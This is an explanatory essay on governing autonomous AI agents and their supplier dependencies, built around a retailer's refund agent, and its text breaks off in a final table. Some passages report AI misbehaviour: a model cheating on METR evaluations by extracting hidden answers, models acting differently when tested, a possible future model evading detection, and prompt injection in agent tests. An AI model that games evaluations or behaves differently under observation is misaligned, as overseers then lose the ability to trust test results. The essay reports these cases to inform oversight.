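# Revising AI Governance as Systems Grow More Autonomous and Depend on a Few Providers

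## What are autonomous AI systems and upstream providers?

Autonomous AI systems carry out tasks with little or no human direction while they work. They write and test software, answer customers, move money and update company records. Most run on a large general-purpose model that another company developed, often in data centres that a third company owns. Rules for these systems therefore have to address both how much a system may do on its own and how far the organisation using it depends on suppliers it does not control.

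### Agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, using tools such as software, files or payments. But Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition, and two leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines agents as systems that complete tasks independently for a user. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, emphasizes that a language model (an AI model that interprets and produces text) directs its own steps and tool use.

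There is more agreement about an agent's parts. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, publishes guidance for organisations that use agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simple agent as built around a language model, which interprets a request and works out the steps. The agent also has written instructions that set its role and limits, a memory of earlier exchanges, and tools for reading or changing things outside the agent.

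The tools account for most of the difference in risk. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot usually does harm when a person acts on what it wrote, whereas an agent can do harm directly. The index documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, and its entry test is a fair guide to what counts as an agent in practice. A system had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own from a general instruction, and to alter things on a computer as well as read them.

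### Capability, permission and autonomy

Capability is what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone permits it. Permission is what the system is allowed to do, including which databases it can read, whether it can change a record, and how much money it can send. Autonomy is how much it may do without a person deciding or approving each action at the time. IMDA draws a similar distinction between permission, which it calls "action-space", and autonomy. An agent with permission to pay out any sum has very little autonomy if an employee must approve every payment. An agent that can only read order records might still run all night unattended.

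Engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil have designed its approval process for agents to separate what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that the company deliberately allows to do less than they can. One finds gaps in the data from drilling sensors, diagnoses the cause from log files and starts jobs that fill the gaps. It can run the whole sequence from a single request, but a person supervises it and approves the consequential steps, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt data that other systems rely on. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

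A weak system can have wide powers, because ordinary software does not tie an agent's permissions to its capability. An access setting that lets an agent issue payments works whether or not the underlying model is competent. ExxonMobil's scheme does make this link, but only as one company's policy. Reviewers first assess what a system can do and then choose a degree of autonomy no higher than that, so a less capable system gets more freedom than a more capable one only within a narrow scope. Defaults offer partial protection. In HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents from templates, actions require approval unless the customer chooses otherwise. However, Staufer and colleagues note that agents set to start automatically, for instance when a database record changes, can run in the background without any approval.

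An agent's autonomy can't be determined from its model alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on this, from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in more than 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than users were giving them.

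That conclusion is plausible for programming, where a user can run the code to see whether it works. It may not apply to jobs where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it, as Anthropic acknowledges. The length of a run is also only a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

### A refund agent and its suppliers

A retailer might use an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a coat arrived torn, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, and then either sends the money back or passes the case to an employee. Such products are already on sale. The software company Intercom says its customer-service agent, Fin, checks order status and issues refunds.

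The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or products. It grants the agent its permissions and autonomy. For example, it might let the agent issue refunds of up to £50 alone and require approval for larger ones. The £50 limit is then a checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a person approves the next action.

The retailer buys the finished agent from a software vendor. The vendor relies on upstream providers, the companies that supply the model, cloud service or chips on which others build. The model is a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that serves as the base for many products. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) count one organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The position is therefore relative, and the vendor is upstream of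 the retailer but downstream of the model's developer. They prefer to describe the supply chain as a network because a single firm often holds several positions. Google, for example, develops models and also rents out the computing on which other companies' products run.

| Layer | Examples | What it can change, limit or stop | What the retailer can see of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The retailer | Permissions, refund limits, approvals, the agent's access to payments | Its own orders, payments and complaints |
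| Software vendor | Salesforce, Intercom | The product's features, the range of models, the retailer's account | Settings, and whatever logs the vendor offers |
| Model developer | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | The model's behaviour, price, terms of use and retirement date | Published documents and notices, and the model's outputs |
| Cloud company | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud | Computing capacity, regions, the vendor's or developer's account | Little beyond public notices of faults |
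| Chip designers and manufacturers | Nvidia, AMD, TSMC | The supply and price of new chips | Almost nothing |

The retailer's control over the model depends on the vendor. Salesforce's *Supported Models* describes a fairly open arrangement for Agentforce, its product for building business agents. The default is a mix of models that Salesforce selects and manages, but a customer can switch to another option, choose a specific model for a particular agent, or connect a model through its own account with a provider. By contrast, Intercom's *AI model training and fine-tuning* states that customers cannot select the models behind Fin. Intercom does publish a list of its outside AI providers, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's cloud, as well as Anthropic's models running on Amazon's cloud. Fin now also uses models that Intercom built for customer service, so some of the work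 no longer goes to outside providers.

Even customers who can choose a model can't keep it indefinitely, because Salesforce reroutes requests to a replacement when the developer retires it. Salesforce's customer documentation describes one Agentforce option as using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but the same document lists Sonnet 4 among the models whose requests now go to Sonnet 4.6. Salesforce advises customers to test each part of their application on the replacement before the old model shuts down. If a retailer doesn't do this, its refund agent will probably keep working after the shutdown, but with a different model making its judgements.

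The model's developer has the most influence on what the agent does. Training shapes how the model interprets an ambiguous complaint, how closely it follows the returns policy and when it declines to act. A developer that serves the model from its own systems can also limit or cut off a customer's use. It has no such control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them without the developer's continued permission.

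The retailer sees the model's work only from outside. Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* promises customers an audit log of every interaction with a model. The log would show what the refund agent received and produced, but not why the model weighed the facts as it did. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines a company that must explain its predictions while relying on someone else's model. The company cannot probe that model as it could its own, so it has to build its explanation from those its suppliers pass down, which can become less accurate along the way. A customer who asks why the agent refused a refund may get a less accurate answer for the same reason.

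The developer of the underlying model also has limited information. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to link the separate requests from a customer's agent into one continuous piece of work, and that it cannot tell whether a person later reviews the result. The developer that could alter the refund agent's behaviour may therefore have only a partial idea of what the agent is for.

Nearly all AI deployments depend on the big cloud companies for computing, storage and networks, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). The model and the cloud it runs on are separate dependencies, so a vendor can switch clouds and keep the same model. When a request to OpenAI fails, for example, Salesforce can send it to the same model on Microsoft's cloud.

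Chipmakers influence AI systems more slowly. They play no part in an individual refund, and a chip already in a data centre normally keeps running whatever its manufacturer decides next. Their decisions affect how much computing capacity the cloud companies can add, and at what price.

The retailer's surest way to stop the agent is to revoke its access to the payment system, which requires no one else's cooperation. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. Four agents that act on their own had no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms only offered a way to stop every agent at once. A retailer that used such a built-in control to halt faulty refunds would also halt the agent that answers delivery questions. Revoking the refund agent's access to payments would leave the other agent running.

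### Who sets the rules, and who answers for the agent

Governance covers four kinds of rule and control, and the refund agent falls under all of them:

- **Laws.** In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives shoppers rights over faulty goods, and those rights hold whether a person or an agent handles the claim.
- **Regulators' guidance.** The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, uses a refund agent as one of its worked examples. In the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the advice is to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers, and to correct it quickly if, say, it overlooks an extended returns period. Guidance of this kind moves fast. IMDA first published its framework in January 2026 and, as the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI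 Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records, revised it on 20 May.
- **Developers' safety policies.** These are a company's own commitments about how it will test and restrict its AI, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Staufer and colleagues found references to a policy of this type for 15 of the 30 agents, and no such documentation for ten.
- **Deployers' internal controls.** ExxonMobil's review of each agent is one instance, and the retailer's £50 limit is another.

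The CMA is clear that a business is responsible for what its AI agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A breach of consumer law can cost the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The comparison with an employee is fair to customers, who did not choose the vendor, but it fits the retailer's powers less well. A retailer can rewrite the agent's instructions and narrow its permissions, but it cannot retrain another company's model or stop the developer from retiring it.

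IMDA advises deployers to settle security and performance guarantees in their contracts with suppliers, and to look for products that give each agent narrowly limited credentials and record every tool call. If a supplier offers too little of this, the deployer should consider another product or reduce what the agent may do. On this advice, how much freedom a retailer can sensibly give its refund agent depends partly on what suppliers let the retailer see and control.

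An agent's autonomy also depends partly on the upstream model. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. If a vendor moved the refund agent to a model that asked fewer questions, the agent would settle more doubtful claims alone, even if the retailer changed no settings. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so a similar change in one of these families could affect many deployers at once.

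## Why do AI rules go out of date as systems become more autonomous?

Many AI rules suit a system that produces a score or text and leaves a person to decide how to use it. These rules rest on five assumptions: a person sees each output before it takes effect, tests before release predict how the system will behave in use, the system stays the same between reviews, legal definitions and computing thresholds identify the dangerous systems, and each system has one owner. Each assumption becomes less reliable as a system does more on its own.

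### A person sees the output before it takes effect

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) found that existing payment frameworks assume a human approves the payment, and that they do not fit an agent that pays on someone's behalf. The review studied how AI may change consumer finance for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how UK financial firms treat their customers.

Having a person review every consequential action quickly gets expensive. Suppose an organisation runs 200 agents, and each takes 50 such actions an hour, such as issuing a refund or changing a customer's record. A reviewer who spends a minute on each action can check 60 an hour, so the organisation would need about 167 reviewers to check all 10,000.

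Two people can check a random 1% of actions, but each harmful action then has a 99% chance of going unseen. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, one happens every hour on average, and the reviewers see one about every 100 hours. It would take about 69 harmful actions for the reviewers to have an even chance of seeing at least one. Random checks work much better for common faults. If 5% of refunds were wrong, the first hour's 100 checks would find about five.

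Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents in use suggests that the two reviewers would be more useful checking only irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones, and two people could check them all. The real number would probably be higher, because Anthropic's sample also includes trivial steps. The organisation would also need a reliable way to identify irreversible actions beforehand. In Anthropic's study, Claude classified the tool calls, and staff could not inspect the underlying data by hand.

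The same study found that people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. In Claude Code, experienced users approve fewer steps in advance but interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, and it may be right. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). These figures show that users pay attention to the work, but they don't measure how many harmful actions users let through.

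Reviewers may also accept a bad output because a machine produced it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from about 82% to under 50%. The experiment did not involve agents, but someone who approves a refund every minute has less time than a radiologist and usually less training. A rule that only requires a human to approve each action could therefore lead to many approvals with little scrutiny.

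### Tests before release predict behaviour in use

Developers do much of their testing before a model has access to real records and payments, and the results may not hold once it does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests when they operate as agents than when they operate as chatbots. In those cases, testing a model only as a chatbot would understate its risk as an agent.

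Other faults only appear in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reliance on outdated information as an example. A refund agent might pass every test, then months later apply a returns policy that the retailer has replaced. According to Vietnam Investment Review's coverage of the same report, some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to match.

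METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a related problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misbehaviour was so open, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to evade detection. METR argues that evaluators can't determine this with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. So a clean result, which would count as a pass under a testing rule, becomes harder to interpret as models improve.

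### The system stays the same between reviews

Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models (the most capable available) between late 2025 and July 2026. A retailer that reviews its refund agent every January could find that the vendor has changed the underlying model more than once since the last review.

The way people supervise an agent also changes. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An auditor who examined the tool in August would have recorded closer supervision than staff were giving it by December, even though nobody had broken a rule.

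### Legal definitions and computing thresholds pick out the dangerous systems

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and they place extra duties on its developer. The threshold is fixed unless the European Commission amends it, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing.

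Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a level took 10^25 operations at the start, then after *t* months it takes

10^25 × 2^(−*t*/8).

EU negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023. For December 2026, 36 months later, the calculation gives about 4.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly one twenty-third of the original amount. A developer could then match a model that had just crossed the threshold while staying far below it.

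The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from five to 14 months, so the compute needed could fall by anywhere from sixfold to almost 150-fold over three years. The estimate is also based on how well models published between 2012 and 2023 predict text, so applying it to the agents of 2026 is an extrapolation. But even the slowest rate in the range would weaken the threshold considerably within one revision cycle of the law.

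A count of training operations also leaves out whatever a company adds after training. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates the length of task GPT-4o could complete at 9.2 minutes with one set of testing software and 6.0 minutes with another. The margins of error overlap, but the difference across the individual tasks was statistically significant. The count doesn't include permissions either, such as access to a company's payments.

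The best argument for compute thresholds is that developers can calculate a model's compute in advance, and the model's behavior can't change the figure. The thresholds are therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, though they are a poor test of safety.

Definitions based on activities have a similar weakness. UK law requires firms that give personal financial advice to be authorised, but a general-purpose assistant may produce something very like advice without clearly carrying out the regulated activity. Around 26% of people in the FCA's consumer research trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, while about 9% use traditional regulated advice. Regulated firms told Mills that the rules restrict them from offering similar personal support.

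### One system has one owner

The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals at financial firms accountable for the areas they run. This approach suits a system that one firm builds and operates, but responsibility is harder to trace when several companies are involved. If a retailer's AI refund agent starts refusing valid claims, the cause could be the retailer's instructions, an update to the vendor's product or a new version of the model, and each company holds only part of the evidence. The law can still hold the retailer responsible to the customer, as the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) does, but that doesn't help the retailer find the fault.

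Customers may soon have agents too. Mills expects some of them to compare products, switch providers and make claims. A dispute over a torn coat could then involve two agents with different owners, each following its instructions correctly. Mills also suggests that many customers' agents could keep moving savings in search of better rates, which could change how banks price accounts even though no single firm or customer had done anything wrong. Mills presents this as theoretical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is similarly cautious about agents colluding or failing together, since there is little empirical evidence so far.

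### How quickly agents' abilities are growing

The best-known measure of how fast agents are improving is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each AI agent six attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

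*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than a person would be.

In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these abilities are also becoming more difficult to measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can complete now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR had put the doubling time at about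 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023.

At the latest rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three. The trend may not last three years, but even one year of it is a large change for a rule reviewed annually.

The horizon itself is much less certain than its growth. Only 31 tasks in the set METR used until its recent update would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable, and the new version adds much longer tasks. The estimate also depends on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheats. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got a horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of the three robust.

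Outside analysts have checked METR's statistics. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a law set stricter duties at, say, a 40-hour horizon, whether a system met that threshold would depend heavily on the analyst's choices.

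A 50% success rate is also far too low for most unattended work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of about 12 hours at 50% but only 70 minutes at 80%. The tasks are tidier than most jobs, because they come with full instructions and a computer can usually mark the result. The models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful.

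Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. Naam compares an extrapolation of METR's time-horizon measure to September 2026, which gave 26.7 hours at 80% success, with OpenAI's figures for work inside the company. The extrapolation was 133 times higher, which puts OpenAI's estimate at about 12 minutes. The comparison is not like for like, because the two numbers come from different tasks and the first is projected from another index of ability. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a long time horizon as permission to leave an agent alone for a week. METR's data are better evidence that abilities are changing quickly than that any particular agent is ready for more autonomy.

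### Acting too early or too late

Technology changes faster than law, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between, and lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models that were not in the original proposal.

Even specialists struggle to keep up with AI progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours. By 5 March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the software forecasts already looked much too conservative.

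The pacing problem is less severe when people give agents less freedom than the models could handle, as Claude Code's users did. But a company can close that gap in an afternoon by changing its approval settings, so regulators gain little time.

Faster lawmaking would not solve everything. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma now named after him. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that change is slow and expensive. For example, a retailer can easily redesign a refund agent during a trial, but it has far fewer options after closing the department that handled refunds, even if it then knows exactly what is wrong.

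The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" specific to general-purpose AI. Its abilities grow quickly, while evidence about risks and safeguards arrives slowly. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Agents are a good example because, according to the report, systematic tests of their reliability are few and lack common standards.

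The future pace is uncertain too. The report, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, treats a slowdown, steady progress and dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030. Some of the evidence isn't public. METR recently examined how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic, and Naam complains that the company made METR redact the most compelling parts. The dilemma would be milder for a regulator with the power to see such material than for one that relies on published reports.

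These points favour early measures that a government can reverse and requirements to collect evidence, though they don't settle whether to act early. The same reasoning supports building review dates into the law.

### Do outcome-based rules last longer?

Mills is more optimistic about existing law. The UK's financial rules mostly set out what firms must achieve and leave the method to them, and Mills concludes that this framework remains sound. The Consumer Duty, for instance, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, whether clerks, ordinary software or an agent does the work. Firms that responded to the review wanted clearer guidance on AI within the existing system and did not ask for a new one. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 supports the same view outside finance, since it protects the refund agent's customers without mentioning agents.

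The review also identifies where five parts of the framework work less well. It orders AI uses by the role left to people: using AI as a tool, working with it, choosing among its recommendations, approving actions it has prepared, and only monitoring it.

| Part of the UK framework | Purpose | Difficulty starts when | Problem once people only monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Holds named managers accountable | People approve actions that AI prepares | Managers struggle to show meaningful control |
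| Consumer Duty | Requires good outcomes for customers | People approve actions that AI prepares | Customers' consent and understanding become doubtful |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Separates regulated advice from general information | AI recommends and people decide | AI may manage money outside the advice rules |
| Regulatory perimeter | Defines which activities need authorisation | People and AI work together | Influential AI platforms may fall outside regulation |
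| Operational resilience | Limits disruption to important services | People use AI only as a tool | Failures may spread quickly across firms |

The table partly supports Mills's argument. The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which concern results and responsibility, hold up longest, while the two rules that depend on classifying activities run into trouble sooner. But operational resilience rules also concern outcomes, since each firm sets a limit on how long an important service can be down. They come under strain first because one firm can't control whether a supplier it shares with its competitors fails. Outcome-based rules seem to last when the firm responsible for the result can also influence it, and autonomy often reduces that influence.

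This is a weak test because the table records the review's judgement, not measurements. Mills had helped create the Consumer Duty and drew on 140 written submissions, many from an industry that knows the current rules well.

An outcome-based rule can also remain valid but become harder to enforce. Mills warns that if an agent makes thousands of small decisions about someone's savings, the customer may lose money before noticing anything, and consent given once at the start may not be enough. Firms have asked what "reasonable steps" a senior manager must take when AI acts with little supervision. A useful answer will have to cover details such as testing, records and approvals. Those details will go out of date, but if they are set out in guidance, a regulator can usually revise them faster than a parliament can amend a statute.

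This approach suits finance unusually well because firms can count most losses and repay them. A hospital can't take back the wrong drug once a patient has received it, and ExxonMobil can't retrieve the wrong equipment from the bottom of a well. When damage can't be reversed, rules need to require specific steps before the agent acts, as well as good outcomes.

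## Which controls suit which degree of autonomy?

The controls an organisation should require depend on how much an agent does before a person checks its work. If an agent only suggests refunds and an employee pays them, the employee may catch each bad suggestion, but an agent that pays refunds itself can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices. Researchers and companies have drawn up graded scales of autonomy to help match controls to agents, but the scales measure different things.

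### Three scales of autonomy

Graded scales of automation are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank, who in 1978 described ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. The car industry's levels of driving automation are a later example.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the user's role:

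1. Operator: the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks for advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
4. Approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants approval for a consequential action.
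5. Observer: the user can read the agent's logs and switch it off, but cannot steer it.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision for the designer. They illustrate this with a research assistant that studies how generative AI has affected the US economy, keeping the model, tools and request the same at all five levels of autonomy.

Zheng and colleagues describe the five-level scale ExxonMobil uses to decide what an agent may do. At A1, the agent does one small task when a person calls on it. At A2, it gives advice. At A3, it carries out a series of actions under supervision, and each action needs a person's approval, a way to undo it or some other means of limiting the damage. At A4, people set the goal and the limits but don't approve individual steps, even irreversible ones. At A5, the agent runs a whole operation under policies people set beforehand. Reviewers start at the highest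 level the system's capability supports and move down until the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

A third scale, by Morris and colleagues, ranks agents by the AI's role. Lassiter and Bent set it beside the user-role scale by Feng and colleagues. People could easily confuse the two because both use the word "consultant". In the Morris scale, the AI is the consultant at level 2 and works only when a person calls on it, whereas in the Feng scale, the user is the consultant at level 3 and the agent leads. A contract that allowed "consultant-level autonomy" could therefore refer to either arrangement.

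The scales also differ on which agents count as highly autonomous. Suppose an agent reads order records overnight and leaves a report in the morning, and nobody can steer it while it works. It belongs at the top of Feng's scale, but ExxonMobil would probably rate it A2 because it only produces analysis. Feng and colleagues measure the user's involvement and treat the agent's tools separately. ExxonMobil also considers how far the damage could spread and whether anyone could undo it.

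The refund agent that pays up to £50 on its own is at the approver level on Feng's scale. On ExxonMobil's scale, it might be A3 if an employee watches its work and the retailer can limit the damage, or A4 if nobody supervises individual payments. ExxonMobil's scale is the better guide to controls because it accounts for consequences, though Zheng and colleagues have not yet studied how consistently reviewers assign its levels.

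Feng and colleagues propose a test to make their autonomy levels less subjective. Evaluators first run the agent without help, then gradually add help from a user until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least help it needs determines its level. But this test could understate the autonomy of an unreliable agent. An agent that pays refunds without asking anybody, and often gets them wrong, might fail the unaided round and receive a low level. It would still act alone in practice, and it would need tight limits more than a competent agent would.

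### What each control prevents

Narrow permissions limit the damage from any mistake, since an agent can't delete records it has no access to. They also help against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. When Google, IMDA and two other Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer, instructions from a malicious chatbot sometimes led the agent to open arbitrary web addresses. IMDA advises organisations to enforce permissions in the software around the agent, because an agent may disregard a written instruction not to use a tool. A notice of joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies lists privilege escalation among the new risks of agents (CISA, 2026). This happens when an agent, or someone who has tricked it, gains more access than the owner intended.

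Giving each agent its own identity lets an organisation trace an action to one agent and cut off that agent alone. If five agents share an account, a retailer may not know which one sent a payment. IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a responsible person or department and listing it in a central register. Records should also show whether an agent acted on its own or for a particular user. Existing identity systems handle this poorly when one agent serves several people with different permissions, or when an agent starts further agents.

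Spending and rate limits cap how much an agent may spend, or how often it may use a tool, in a given period. Without them, a faulty agent can repeat an error as fast as the software allows.

Checkpoints are most useful before irreversible actions. IMDA's examples include payments, permanent deletions and messages to outsiders. It also suggests checkpoints for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should block it. Too many requests make approval a formality, so the Chinese technology company Tencent varies how often CodeBuddy, its programming agent, needs approval. CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs permission to edit them, which lasts for one session. An engineer can permanently approve a particular command for a project, though a suspicious variation of it can still trigger a new request.

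Logs help an organisation find the cause of a failure and work out which customers to compensate. IMDA advises storing them so that nobody can delete them. Some logs also include the model's stated reasoning. In the Singapore tests, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its logged reasoning suggested that it sometimes judged these details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything. These explanations gave the testers something to correct, but IMDA warns that stated reasoning may not faithfully explain what a model did, so a record of tool calls is better evidence of what happened.

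Live monitoring shortens the time a fault can go unnoticed, which matters because a kill switch doesn't help until someone knows there is a reason to use it. Meghji argues in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code* that the worst case for a bank is a model that makes slightly wrong decisions every day for months. IMDA suggests automatic alerts for events such as repeated failed tool calls. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones should pause the agent until a person has reviewed them.

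Reversal limits how long the harm lasts, but whether it is possible depends heavily on the task. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits changes to a code repository, where engineers can restore the earlier version, with one that controls an industrial chemical process. Refunds fall between the two. The retailer can ask for the money back, but some customers will have spent it or will refuse. Holding each refund for an hour would make reversal easier but slow the service.

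A switch to stop the agent is the last resort, and it needs testing because people rarely use it. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) recommends drills in which engineers deliberately cause a fault and check that the safeguards respond. A drill for the refund agent should also include the restart, because if the agent stops after sending a payment but before recording it, it might pay the customer again when it resumes. The organisation also has to decide who may use the switch. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights argues that a bank must settle this before an incident, since a model can repeat a fault across thousands of decisions while managers work out who is in charge.

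### Can banks stop a failing model?

The survey described in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026), an article in the trade publication American Banker, did not measure how many banks lack a way to stop a model, although the headline suggests that most do.

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April 2026, at institutions ranging from community banks with under $1 billion in assets to banks with more than $50 billion. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software and services, so it has a commercial interest in banks feeling unprepared.

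The survey asked respondents which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. About 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, and 34% chose kill-switch protocols, the procedures for shutting a model down. The 72% is the sum of these two groups.

Each person gave one answer, so someone at a bank with a well-tested kill switch could still choose it as the weakest of four strong areas, while someone at a bank without one might choose regulatory reporting. Wolters Kluwer's press release (2026) described the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", which is a stronger claim than their answers support. The survey shows only that about a third of these professionals regard stopping a model as their institution's weakest area of incident response. They work in an unusually closely supervised industry, and the survey provides no evidence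 about retailers or hospitals.

### From suggesting refunds to paying them

The table lists controls for the refund agent under each of the five user roles, adding more as the agent's autonomy grows. Each row includes the controls from the rows above it unless otherwise noted. The pairing of controls with roles draws on Feng and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and IMDA, but none of them gives this exact list.

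| User's role | What the refund agent does | Closest ExxonMobil level | Controls to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Finds the returns policy or an order when an employee asks | A1 or A2 | Read-only access, its own identity, logs |
| Collaborator | Drafts a decision, which the employee edits before paying | A2 | A record of how often employees change the draft |
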